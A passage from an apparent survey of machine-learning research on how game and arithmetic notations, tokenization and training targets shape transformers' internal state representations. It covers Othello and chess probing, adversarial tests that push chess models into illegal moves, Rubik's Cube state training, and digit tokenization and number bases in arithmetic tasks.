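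The agreement among the seven models shows that the original result was not specific to one architecture. However, all seven learned from the same kind of move sequence, in which neighbouring squares tend to occur in related contexts. Similar features could therefore come from either the statistics of the text or a reconstructed board. Agreement about where the squares lie also does not show whether the models track which discs are on them.

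### Is this a world model?

Li and colleagues presented their result as evidence against the view that language models learn only "surface statistics", meaning correlations in the text that do not reflect the process behind it. Few people now dispute that the board can be decoded from their model, Othello-GPT, or that editing the model's representation of the board changes the predicted moves. People still disagree about how much of the model's behaviour this representation explains, and whether a "world model" should also support new tasks and unfamiliar positions.

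Nanda and colleagues, who found the linear representation, also gave some of the reasons for doubt. They expected the model to compute the board first and then the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, however, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, simple cues, such as whether an empty square has discs around it, may be enough to identify legal moves. The model still used its board representation late in the game, since editing it worked there too, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms operate side by side.

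Hazineh and colleagues found that linear probes could read much of the board from one-layer models, but editing that information did not change the models' predictions as expected. A one-layer model with a single attention head played legal moves about 95% of the time. In the eight-layer model, edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where the probes were close to their most accurate.

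Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, propose a different test, based on how a model generalizes from a few examples of a new task. In their *inductive bias probe*, they give each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled move sequences, and record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. Let $\phi(x)$ be the board after the moves $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The first measure is whether the model *respects state*, by giving the same answer for different move sequences that lead to the same board:

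$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

The second is whether it *distinguishes state*, by not systematically giving the same answer for different boards:

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures, one for respecting state and one for distinguishing it, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that gave the same answer for every board would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish it. The measures depend only on whether two boards are the same, so it makes no difference whether pieces are labelled "mine" or "black".

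Vafa and colleagues' Othello transformer chose legal moves 99.9% of the time, but scored only 0.70 for respecting the board state and 0.62 for distinguishing between states. A transformer with no prior Othello training, fine-tuned on the same labels, scored 0.71 and 0.84. On pairs of different boards, the trained transformer's score for distinguishing them was 0.63 when their legal moves differed and 0.46 when their legal moves were the same. All five architectures they tested scored higher when the legal moves differed. When they fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the answers were often wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. They conclude that the models are biased towards the set of legal next moves rather than the full board, and they report a comparable failure for a model of planetary orbits.

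This tendency is unsurprising given Dalla Riva's theorem. If all legal moves are equally likely, a model can represent two boards with the same legal moves identically without increasing its next-token loss. If the boards allow different moves later, a transformer can still use the move list to recompute the difference.

One answer from defenders of the probing results is that the two methods measure different things. The interventions show that the model uses its representation of the board for the task it was trained on, while the inductive bias probe shows what the model learns from fine-tuning on 100 arbitrary labels. A model could accurately represent both the board and the order of the moves. Fine-tuning might then rely on the order, which would lower the score for respecting state even though the model still represented the board.

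The score for distinguishing state has a similar weakness. The test sequences are all reorderings of one set of opening moves, so many of the boards are alike. A learner with perfect access to the squares might reasonably generalize from one board to a similar one, which would lower its score. Pairs of boards with the same legal moves are also likely to be more alike than other pairs, which could explain part of the gap.

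Vafa and colleagues' own transfer tests also support the defenders. They fine-tuned models to predict whether black or white had more discs on the board. The transformer trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the one without Othello training. Training on move lists evidently taught the model something useful about the board, even though the model did poorly when the labels were random. Vafa and colleagues can reply that several descriptions of the state may be decodable from the same activations, and that good transfer to some functions of the board does not show that the model organizes its knowledge around the board.

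### Forcing chess models into illegal moves

A model that has correctly learned the rules of chess should never play an illegal move, even in unusual positions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tests chess models against opponents that try to lead them into illegal moves. The opponents play White and make only legal moves. The strongest one looks one move ahead and chooses the move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

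One study trained 24 models with the same architecture on chess games in UCI notation, using every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the Stockfish engine, and 16 million human games from Lichess. The first objective was next-token prediction, and the second trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal moves. The other two objectives each combined one of these with a linear probe, which was trained together with the model to predict the board position.

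On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then started 1,000 games against each opponent from ten-move openings taken from the training data. They also tested the Lichess models from openings of 60 random moves, 30 for each player. The table gives the percentage of games in which a model trained on next-token prediction eventually played an illegal move.

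| White's strategy | 10M random games | 16M Lichess games | Lichess model after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the chance of an illegal reply | 97 | about 38 | 86 |
| Play random legal moves | 67 | 11 | 50 |
| Maximize the board probe's error | 54 | about 6 | 25 |
| Play the model's own preferred legal move | 17 | 29 | 35 |

The strongest opponent succeeded in at least 97% of games against all twelve models trained on random games. The Lichess model seemed much safer until random openings led to positions unlike those in normal play. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it tends to steer games back towards familiar positions, which hides the gaps in what it has learned about the rules. Many models, especially those trained to predict all legal moves, also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in the training data. Game length alone should not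 cause a model to fail if it relies only on the current board.

Training a model to report the board had almost no effect on how often it broke the rules. At least in this setup, learning to report the board did not make the model use it. The extra objective only trained the model to predict the board, whereas writing the board into the text would also give it the board as input.

Balogh and Jelasity also found little sign that the board decoded by the probe determined the model's moves. Choosing White's moves to confuse the probe was usually less effective than random play at making the model play an illegal move. In the models with the three largest datasets, when this strategy produced an illegal move, the move would have been legal on the probe's board in only 2–19% of cases. The probe usually had the relevant squares right even though the model's move was illegal. The changes to the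 activations that would most improve the probe's answer were almost unrelated to those that would most improve the predicted move.

The apparent conflict between these results and Karvonen's may come partly from probing different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer. Karvonen's probes were most accurate at layer 12 of 16, and Hazineh and colleagues found that edits to the last layers of their Othello model had no effect, while edits to the middle layers worked. By the last layer, a model may already have used the board to choose a move. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the board representation in the middle layers, so they cannot rule this out. Their evidence that the models break the rules, however, doesn't depend on the probe. Both sets of results would fit a model whose moves depend partly on an imperfect representation of the board and partly on other mechanisms.

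### What one notation cannot show

None of these studies changes only the notation, so they can't show that the format caused a particular representation. Karvonen's PGN names the piece in most moves, while Balogh and Jelasity's UCI text names only squares. But the two studies also differ in model size, tokenization and the layer probed, and any of these differences could explain why one found that the model's representation of the board affected its moves and the other mostly did not.

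Comparing Othello with chess is no more informative, because the rules change along with the text. The explanation for "mine" and "yours" has the same problem. It relies on both the missing colour labels and the symmetry of the rules, and no experiment has varied one without the other. These studies instead compare different sets of games written in the same notation. Models trained on random games, human games and larger collections differed in how they represented the board and where they failed, and Karvonen's also contained an estimate of the players' skill. A comparison of notations therefore has to use the same games in both versions, or it may measure the effect of the games instead.

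## Experiments that change the notation of the same game

Toshniwal and colleagues trained chess models on the same games in plain UCI notation and in *randomly annotated piece type* (RAP) notation, which is UCI with a piece letter before some moves, chosen at random.

The game records used for testing contain no piece letters, so the model has to work out the pieces from the moves alone. Any improvement must therefore come from what it learned in training.

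Toshniwal and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 positions from games outside the training set, each after 51 to 100 moves. They gave it the moves so far and the starting square of the piece that moved next, which was never a pawn, and checked whether its top prediction was a legal landing square. The last three columns of the table count the main kinds of illegal prediction.

| Training games | Notation in training | Legal (%) | Impossible for that piece | Path blocked | Own king left in check |
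|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | Plain UCI | 74.0 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 15,000 | With random letters | 88.4 | 20 | 58 | 38 |
| 50,000 | Plain UCI | 92.9 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 50,000 | With random letters | 94.9 | 3 | 30 | 18 |
| 200,000 | Plain UCI | 97.7 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 200,000 | With random letters | 97.0 | 0 | 19 | 11 |

With 15,000 games, the letters naming each piece's type improved accuracy by 14.4 percentage points, entirely by reducing errors about piece type. The model stopped moving bishops like knights, but it ran into other pieces as often as before.

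With 200,000 games, the benefit was gone. The model trained on plain UCI made only one error about the type of piece, so adding letters could correct almost nothing. The model trained with letters scored 97.0%, against 97.7% for plain UCI, a difference of seven positions, which is too few to show that the letters did harm. When the tester instead chose a different piece that could legally move, the model trained with letters was still slightly ahead, at 93.1% against 91.9%.

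One would expect this pattern from Dalla Riva's theorem if a model needs more games to learn a distinction when plain UCI penalizes it less often for missing that distinction.

With 15,000 games in plain UCI, doubling the number of layers to 24 and widening the model reduced accuracy from 74.0% to 67.8%, so a larger model did not make up for the missing letters. The effect of a format also depends on the architecture. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored 60.2% without the letters and 59.5% with them on the same number of games.

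### Reading the letters and learning from them

Some results help separate the letters' two roles in training, as targets and as input. The best proportion of annotated moves was 25% for the two smaller datasets and 15% for the largest. When every training move had a letter, the model predicted games without letters very badly, presumably because it had learned to read the piece type instead of working it out.

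Toshniwal and colleagues also trained a version with the piece letters on every move, in both training and testing. With 15,000 games, this model made only one piece-type error, but it chose a blocked path 99 times, and its overall accuracy was 87.0%. So a model that could read the piece types at test time chose legal moves no more often than one that had to work them out. Some of the blocked-path errors probably occurred in positions where the model would otherwise have got the piece type wrong.

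A tester can also use the letters to check whether the model predicts where a piece stands. After `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6`, White's knights are on f3 and b1. If the tester adds `N`, a model trained with random letters should continue with one of those two squares. The model predicted the square of a suitable piece 91.3% of the time with 15,000 training games, and 100% of the time with 200,000. Accuracy was still 99.6% when the added letter stood for a type of piece other than the one that actually moved next. Where several pieces of the same type could move, the model's highest-ranked predictions were nearly always exactly their squares.

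The version with letters throughout the game record reached 99.2% on this question with 15,000 games. Here the letters did help, because a reader can find a knight by looking for the last moves marked `N`. With 200,000 games, the two versions did equally well.

UCI makes these questions precise because it writes a move as a starting square followed by a destination square. The prompt `B` tests whether the model can locate a bishop, and the prompt `f1` tests whether it can predict where the piece on f1 can go. In standard notation, `B` is normally followed by the destination square, so the tester cannot choose which bishop to ask about, and the model never has to output either bishop's current square. Toshniwal and colleagues rejected standard notation for this reason.

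These questions measure the model's outputs. Toshniwal and colleagues did not train probes on its activations, so we don't know whether the letters changed how the model represents the pieces or only improved its answers.

### Renaming the squares

A notation can also change without adding or hiding any information. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) scrambled the names of the squares in Othello by a fixed scheme and called the result Iago. They trained a single eight-layer transformer on 20 million ordinary games and 20 million Iago games.

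Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" pointed in unrelated directions for the two notations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. Rotating the activation space at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98. Some of this increase is due to the freedom of a rotation in 512 dimensions, since shuffled probes reached 0.68 after the same procedure.

Chawla and colleagues ran a stronger test, using whole activations and new games. They fitted one rotation for all layers, gave the model an ordinary game, and applied the rotation at one layer. For every layer except the last, the model then predicted the correct next moves in Iago notation almost perfectly. Without the rotation, its predictions for Iago were far worse than random guessing.

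Chawla and colleagues trained one model on both notations, and it learned the same structure twice, once for each notation. This is more informative than finding similar representations in separate models, each trained on one notation. A transformer trained from scratch begins with a random vector for every token, so renaming the tokens doesn't change the learning problem, and similar representations would be expected. Chawla and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with several Othello vocabularies, by Hua and colleagues (2024), in which the representations aligned only if the vocabularies shared some tokens.

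Iago meets the condition in Huh and colleagues' proof of convergence, but the real chess notations do not. The result therefore shows that the arbitrary names in a notation matter little, but not what happens when a notation changes which facts the text contains.

### Move lists against FEN

Junkin and Nathanson compared move lists with FEN, which changes the facts in the text along with the notation. The move lists were in PGN, and the FEN strings came from a public collection of positions labelled with the Stockfish engine's best move. They trained three models for 200,000 steps each and measured how often each model chose the engine's best move.

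| | Move-list model | Llama on FEN | Bidirectional FEN model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Trained from scratch | Pretrained language model | Trained from scratch |
| Attention | Causal | Causal | Every token sees every other |
| What the loss covers | Moves played by both sides | Engine's best move | Engine's best move |
| Chose the best move | 40% | 58% | Over 60% |
| Estimated Elo rating | 2000, as White only | 2630 | 2680 |

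The large gap is only weak evidence for their intuition that a model trained on move lists has to rebuild the board before it can choose a move, because the models also differ in many other ways.

The datasets contain different positions and different labels. In the move-list games, full-strength Stockfish played White against engines that ranged from advanced beginner to superhuman, so the model was trained to imitate a lot of weak play by Black. The FEN models were instead trained to predict the engine's best move in every position. The move-list model lost all its games as Black, which is why its rating covers only White. With both colours included, its rating falls to about 1300.

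The Llama model has about 1.3 billion parameters and was pretrained on general text, while the move-list model follows a design with about 50 million parameters. These differences seem to matter. Junkin and Nathanson also trained a fourth model, a pretrained Pythia with 140 million parameters, on FEN for the same number of steps. It won games only against the six weakest of eleven Stockfish settings, so writing out the board was not enough to produce strong play. They could not tell whether the difference between Pythia and Llama came from size or from the quality of pretraining.

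The Llama prompt also lists the legal moves. This list contains a lot of information about the board, and it means the model doesn't have to work out the rules, which is much of what a move-list model has to do. The two models trained from scratch are the most similar pair. They have the same size and training settings, but the FEN model's attention could relate any two squares directly, while the move-list model could attend only to earlier parts of the sequence.

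Junkin and Nathanson also compared the prediction losses of this pair, but the losses are hard to compare because the move-list model uses several tokens for each move and the FEN model uses one. Each result comes from a single training run, which took about three weeks. All the measures test chess skill, and a model could represent the board perfectly but still choose poor moves. Nobody probed these models to find out what they represent.

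The tokenizer had a clearer effect, since neither Llama nor Pythia converged on FEN until each piece and each empty square had its own token. Merged tokens such as `pk` give a pawn a different token beside a king than when it stands alone. Using digits for runs of empty squares makes a square's position in the text depend on all the pieces before it. The new format, which writes `r1bqk2r` as `r.bqk..r`, removes both problems, so each square always has the same position in the string. A text can contain the complete state and still be hard to learn from if its tokens do not correspond to the parts of that state.

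### Notation in reinforcement learning

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* tests several notations on models already trained on general text. It trains them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles from Lichess. A model receives a position and a list of legal moves, writes out its reasoning and picks a move. The reward is a separate chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. The notation tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B.

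Replacing standard notation with UCI made learning much worse for both models. It made little difference whether the prompt described the position with FEN, the full list of moves, or both. Without the list of legal moves, neither model learned anything useful.

The lack of a difference between FEN and move lists seems to contradict Junkin and Nathanson, but these models probably made little use of either. In a separate test, the untrained versions of the models had to take a FEN string and one to five legal moves and write the resulting FEN. Every model scored 0%. Even after reinforcement learning, the models solved only about 25–30% of the puzzles. If a model cannot update a board by a few moves, the format of the board description may hardly matter, and most of the useful information may come from the list of legal moves.

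The study plausibly attributes the advantage of standard notation to the models' greater familiarity with it from pretraining, but standard notation also contains more information. It names the piece and marks captures with `x`, checks with `+` and checkmate with `#`. The puzzles all lead to a tactical win, so these marks often point towards the answer. One example prompt lists `Qg7#` among the legal moves. A model can find that checkmate by looking for the `#`, but in UCI the same move is `g6g7`, which doesn't show that it is checkmate. Testing standard notation without these marks would show how much of the advantage comes from familiarity, but the study did not do this.

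The properties that make UCI good for testing can therefore make it bad for training. In a test, the text should reveal little about the board, so that a correct answer is evidence that the model worked out the position. Toshniwal's models could learn to do this from up to 200,000 complete games. The models in the reinforcement learning study started with little knowledge of chess and had about 19,000 positions to learn from, and a reward for a good move does not show which piece a model overlooked.

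A later study, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), nevertheless chose UCI for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, arguing that the intricacies of standard notation could cause avoidable errors. It shows the model the position as a board drawn in text characters, a format chosen after preliminary tests that also included FEN and FEN with spaces. The model goes through supervised fine-tuning on chess before reinforcement learning, which may give it enough practice with UCI to make up for the notation's rarity in pretraining. If so, UCI's disadvantage would come more from the model's earlier training than from the notation itself.

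### Predicting the state without writing it in the text

*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) changed the output supervision for Rubik's Cube texts while keeping the texts the same. Each text gives the colours of a scrambled cube, followed by a shortest sequence of moves that solves it, but doesn't show the cube's state after each move. The experiments used the small cube, with 24 coloured squares, and the standard one, with 54.

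The ordinary models learned only to predict the next move. Gupta and colleagues gave other models an extra output for every square and trained it to predict that square's colour after each move. Some of these models learned the colours from random moves in a separate stage before training on the solutions, and others learned the colours and solutions together. The colours were only targets and never appeared in the text the models read.

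Linear probes recovered the state of the cube more accurately from the models with this extra training. In one set of runs on the small cube, average probe accuracy was 39% without the separate stage and 75% after a short one. Some improvement is unsurprising because the extra outputs are linear classifiers on the model's last layer, so the training directly rewards the model for storing information in a form that a linear probe can find.

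The interventions are better evidence that the models used this information. Gupta and colleagues replaced the representation of the current cube in the activations with that of a different cube, which was equally far from being solved but shared none of the original's good moves. They then checked whether the model's next move suited the new cube. It did so more often in the models with state training, for both sizes of cube. But the difference could partly reflect better probes, which may give better directions for editing the activations.

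State training also made the models better at solving cubes. The table gives the percentage of standard cubes that each model solved within three moves of the shortest solution, averaged over five training runs. The last column shows the results with reinforcement learning added, in which the model tries to solve each cube several times and receives a reward for success.

| Training | Half of the solutions | All of the solutions | Half, then reinforcement learning on the rest |
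|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| State first, then moves | 23.5 | 24.2 | 27.9 |
| State and moves together | 25.7 | 26.8 | 29.6 |

The models that learned state and moves together trained on the same sequences as the ordinary models, so additional data cannot explain their advantage. Reinforcement learning also improved the models trained on state by about four points and the ordinary models by about two.

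Gupta and colleagues then varied the amount of state training across 41 models for each cube size. Models with higher probe accuracy gained more from reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.80 for the small cube but only 0.35 for the standard one. After they excluded the models with the lowest probe accuracy, the correlations rose to 0.94 and 0.84. They argue that the excluded models were special cases. On the small cube, for example, these models almost never solved anything, so reinforcement learning had no successes to reward. The correlation does not show that better representations caused the gains, because state training could have improved the representations and the gains in separate ways. When they split a fixed amount of data between state training and move training, giving about one eighth to state training worked best.

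In chess, by contrast, training Balogh and Jelasity's models to predict the board did little to stop them from breaking the rules. Against random legal play, this training reduced the failure rate from 10.7% to 7.5% for the Lichess models, but raised it from 67.3% to 69.9% for the models trained on 10 million random games.

The amount of data may explain part of the contrast. Balogh and Jelasity used the same tokenizer as Toshniwal and colleagues, and even their smallest datasets had 500,000 games, more than the 200,000 at which the piece letters had stopped helping. Their models could already decode most of the board, so they had less to learn from the extra objective than the cube models did. The tasks also differ, since a shortest solution depends on the whole cube, while a chess model can often find a legal move without knowing most of the board.

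A training target that depends on more of the board can even make a model less reliable. Training the Lichess models to predict all the legal moves instead of one raised their failure rate against random play from 10.7% to 91.4%, probably in part because models trained this way often broke down in very long games.

### When the full state is the target

*Chess-World-Model* removes move prediction. Its models receive UCI moves, one token per move, and learn to output the complete position after each move. The position has 75 parts, including the 64 squares, the side to move, the castling rights and the move counters. An answer counts as correct only if all 75 are right. This measure is much stricter than the per-square accuracy of a board probe. If a probe gets 99.6% of squares right and its errors are independent, it gets the whole board right only about 77% of the time.

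All the models were trained on human games. The table gives the percentage of positions that transformers of different sizes got exactly right in new human games and in games of random legal moves.

| Parameters | Layers | Human games | Random games cut to human lengths | Full random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1 | 26.7 | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| 8 million | 2 | 74.4 | 39.1 | 8.6 |
| 18 million | 4 | 99.86 | 92.5 | 59.5 |
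| 37 million | 6 | 99.96 | 97.4 | 72.9 |

The results for human games show that a fairly small transformer can compute the full state from UCI when the loss requires it. Memorized positions do not explain this, because the largest transformer still got 99.95% right when the test excluded every position whose board, castling rights and en passant status had occurred in training.

Random games were harder, even though every move in them had occurred in the training data. The largest transformer made errors in 2.6% of positions at human lengths, compared with 0.04% in human games. It had therefore learned to update the board partly in ways that work best for the positions people usually reach. It learned these shortcuts even though training penalized every error in the state after every move, whereas they might be expected in a model trained only to predict moves.

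Full random games average 328 half-moves, compared with 69 for human games, and accuracy falls as the random games go on. Between half-moves 400 and 420, the largest transformer almost never got the complete position right, although 96% of the individual parts were still correct. Some of these failures involved errors in the move counters. Over all the full random games, the transformer had the board right in 81% of positions and both counters right in 85%.

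Newer recurrent networks did better than transformers at small sizes. With about 8 million parameters, the best recurrent network got 88.4% of positions right in the shortened random games, compared with 39.1% for the transformer. This fits Merrill and colleagues' argument that tracking a chessboard is hard for a network with few layers. The difference was much smaller among the largest models, where one recurrent network did slightly worse than the transformer.

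*Chess-World-Model* uses only UCI notation and leaves comparisons of tokenization and training objectives to future work. It therefore shows how well a model can learn to report the state from UCI, but not whether standard notation would make this easier or whether predicting moves would produce the same representation.

### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

A clean comparison would use the same games in each notation and train the same architecture from scratch on each version, with the same attention and several random seeds. Tokenization should also be comparable, with one token for each square or piece. Otherwise, a result like the failure to converge when the tokenizer merges pieces could look like an effect of FEN itself.

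The amount of training is harder to equalize. A UCI move takes two tokens in Toshniwal's scheme, while the FEN string for the Ruy Lopez position has 65 characters. A model trained on FEN therefore sees far fewer positions than one trained on UCI moves if both read the same number of tokens, and receives much more computation if both see the same positions. An experiment would have to report both comparisons. It should also score whole moves instead of tokens, since notations divide a move into different numbers of tokens.

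To separate the effect of reading the state from the effect of predicting it, the experiment needs four versions of the training. With Toshniwal's piece letters, these would be:

- plain UCI, with no letters
- letters in the text but with zero weight in the loss
- no letters in the text, but an extra output that predicts the piece type
- letters in the text and in the loss, as in the original experiment

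Each version would need new probes at the same points in the game, such as the end of every move, and then interventions. The test games should contain no letters. They should include random play as well as human games, because *Chess-World-Model* found errors in random play that human games barely revealed.

No published experiment appears to meet all these conditions. Toshniwal and colleagues came closest to changing only the text, since they held the games and the architecture fixed, but they tested only the model's output. Gupta and colleagues used probes, interventions and several seeds, but changed only the targets. Chawla and colleagues compared internal representations across two notations that contain exactly the same information.

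The missing experiment would take little compute. Toshniwal and colleagues trained their transformer on 200,000 games in less than a day on a single consumer graphics card. The letters they added had the largest effect with 15,000 games, and training on that many took about four hours.

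## Experiments on numbers, coordinates and permutations

Chess experiments usually change what a model reads and what it has to predict at the same time. The two are easier to separate in arithmetic, because researchers can tokenize the question and the answer differently. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) did this in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* to find out whether the effect of tokenization on arithmetic comes from the question or the answer.

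### Input tokens and output tokens

Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on three-digit sums such as 347 + 285 = 632. They wrote numbers either as separate digits or as single tokens, with one token for each number from 0 to 999, and tested all four combinations of input and output format. The architecture and vocabulary were the same in every case, and the loss covered only the answer.

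A model that outputs whole numbers gets a single loss for the entire answer. If the correct answer is 632, this loss depends only on the probability of `632`, so the model gets no credit for preferring 642, which has two digits right, to 117, which has none. A model that outputs digits gets three losses, each for a choice among ten digits. This divides the problem into smaller ones, although random guessing still produces the right answer one time in a thousand.

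The main experiment reversed the digits of each number, so the example became `743 + 582 = 236`. Carries then move in the same direction as the text, so the model can work out each digit of the answer without looking ahead.

The table gives accuracy on new sums, averaged over the five best saved versions of each design. The last column lists which digits of the answer a linear probe could read from the last layer at the equals sign, before the model had written anything.

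| Input | Output | Accuracy | Digits a probe could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 1.000 | Units |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 0.986 | Units |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 0.989 | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 0.853 | All three |

The probe results depended on the output format and hardly at all on the input format. In models that output digits, the accuracy of linear probes for the tens and hundreds digits stayed near the chance level of one in ten at every layer. When models output whole numbers, linear probes could read all three digits by the last layer, although the units digit was harder to read if the input also used whole numbers. Probes with a hidden layer gave broadly similar results.

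Baeumel and colleagues explain this with the *minimal computation hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a model computes what its output supervision requires at the current position, and training does not directly push it to compute more. The model doesn't need the tens digit until the next token, and it can compute it then because both numbers are still in its context.

Training could instead have favoured preparing the later digits in advance, because later positions can attend to the equals sign and their losses influence what the model computes there. Shai and colleagues' transformers kept information that the next token did not depend on. Baeumel and colleagues respond that a model will represent information about later tokens if it needs that information to predict the current one.

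They tested this by writing the digits in the ordinary order, with the hundreds first. To write the 6 in 632, the model has to account for the carry from the tens. The loss at that position still covers only the hundreds digit, but predicting it now requires information about the later digits. Probe accuracy for the second digit rose from 0.11 to 0.29 with digit input, and from 0.12 to 0.69 with whole-number input. For the third digit, which affects the first less often, the corresponding increases were from 0.10 to 0.13 and from 0.18 to 0.56.

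These figures support the hypothesis, but they also suggest some models computed more than the minimum. The first digit depends on the tens only through the carry. If the digits being added are random, a probe given only the carry from the tens could predict the tens digit with an accuracy of about 0.19, far below 0.69. The gap between 0.29 and 0.69 also means the input tokens affected what the models represented, at least in this digit order.

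Accuracy depends on the input format as well as the output format. With whole-number tokens for both, accuracy was 0.853. Changing only the output to digits raised it to 0.986, and changing only the input raised it to 0.989. The claim that performance depends on the output is based mainly on training curves from one combination of learning rate and weight decay, where models with the same output format behaved alike. For both mixed formats, the best model was trained at ten times that learning rate. Digit input may help because a whole-number token doesn't show its digits, so the model has to learn what each of the 1,000 tokens stands for.

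The order of the output digits does not seem to determine the order in which a model learns them. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports experiments with transformers on sums of four numbers, with the digits of the answer in ordinary, reversed and two scrambled orders. The transformers did not learn the digits from the units up, as a person would calculate them, in any of these orders. With the ordinary order, they learned the most significant digit first.

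Forecasting models provide a case where only the input tokens change. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series of measurements, such as electricity use, and predicts the next 96 values. Each token normally contains 16 consecutive values. They used linear probes to read properties such as the variance of those values, and measured how much each attention and MLP step improved the probes. In the first layer, the MLP improved them on average 3.2 times as much as attention did.

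When each token contained a single value, the MLP contributed almost nothing and attention did most of the computation. With two values per token, the MLP contributed again. A variance depends on several values, and the MLP processes one token at a time, so when each token holds one value, attention has to bring the values together first. The models had to output the same forecasts in both cases, so input tokens can change which part of a network does a computation even if output tokens determine what it has to compute.

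General-purpose language models use the same tokenizer for input and output, so the same test can't be run on them. Baeumel and colleagues cite their earlier finding that models with multi-digit tokens develop three arithmetic circuits, one for each digit position, while models with single-digit tokens develop only one. This fits their hypothesis but can't separate the effect of input tokenization from that of output tokenization.

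The difference also complicates comparisons between models. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 have tokens for multi-digit numbers, while Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 write every digit separately, so the two groups learned arithmetic as different prediction tasks. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models tokenized numbers, and 83 compared models of both kinds without mentioning it.

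### How the base affects what a model learns

Writing a number in a different base keeps the same information but changes which facts a reader can get from the last digit or two. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, but divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits.

Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to find the largest number that divides two given numbers. The inputs were random numbers up to a million, and each model used a single base for both inputs and answers. Each model learned a list of divisors and nearly always answered with the largest one on its list that divided both numbers. At first, the list contained only products of the prime factors of the base.

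For example, the greatest common divisor of 45 and 60 is 15. The table shows how three of the models would answer under this rule.

| Base | 45 | 60 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 5 | 6 0 | 5 |
| 30 | 1 15 | 2 0 | 15 |

In base 2, the last digit of 45 shows that it is odd. The model can recognize only powers of two, so it answers 1. In base 10, the last digits, 5 and 0, show that 45 and 60 are both divisible by 5, but the model has not learned to detect their common factor of 3. In base 30, 45 is one thirty and fifteen units, while 60 is two thirties and no units. The last digits, 15 and 0, show that 15 divides both.

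The base-30 model gave the right answer for 94.7% of random pairs and had learned 27 of the possible answers up to 100. In base 31, which is prime, the model scored 61.3% and had learned only two answers, 1 and 31. About 61% of random pairs have no common factor above 1, so a model that always answered 1 would score about the same. Larger models did not help. In base 30, accuracy was 93.3% with fewer than 300,000 parameters and 93.4% with 714 million, and in base 31 it stayed at 61% at every size.

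Dalla Riva's theorem does not predict this difference, because every base distinguishes the same numbers and so allows the same lowest possible loss. The base affects how easily a model learns the distinctions that would reduce the loss.

The choice of base also delays learning more than it prevents learning. With some large bases, models eventually learned to recognize divisors that do not divide the base. One model using base 1000 showed no progress for about 100 rounds of training, then went from almost never recognizing a greatest common divisor of 3 to recognizing it 93% of the time within five rounds.

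The choice of training examples mattered even more. When Charton made small numbers as common as large ones in training, the number of answers learned rose from 2 to 44 in base 31 and from 13 to 48 in base 10. Making larger common divisors more frequent as well raised these figures to 64 and 65, which almost eliminated the difference between the two bases.

Another experiment made every answer up to 100 equally common in training. The base-10 model still sorted pairs into groups by the divisors it could recognize, but the answer it gave for each group kept changing. Although the groups hardly changed, its accuracy fell from 81% to 6% in one round, mainly because it began answering 11 or 19 instead of 1 for pairs in the largest group. Charton inferred this from the models' answers without looking at their activations, and a single accuracy score would not have shown it.

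Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, tried every base from 2 to 57 on a harder problem, a long step in the Collatz sequence. The step starts from an odd number $n$, repeatedly replaces it with $(3n+1)/2$ until the result is even, and then halves that until the result is odd again. Starting from 13, the first rule gives 20, and halving that twice gives the answer, 5. The hard part is knowing how many times to apply each rule. Charton and Narayanan proved that the last binary digits of $n$ determine both counts.

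After about 300 million examples, accuracy was 99.7% in bases 24 and 32, 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. Almost all the even bases reached at least 88%, while most odd ones ended between 55% and 82%. But models in every base learned the same classes of input in the same order, starting with numbers that need each rule only once. These numbers are a quarter of all odd numbers, and they are the only class the base-3 model learned.

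The base-11 model also learned the numbers that need two applications of the first rule and one halving. Judging by its errors, it would answer 10 for 13, because it never halves more than once. In most of the odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were exactly the right answer times two, four or another power of two, because the models did the arithmetic correctly but stopped halving too soon.

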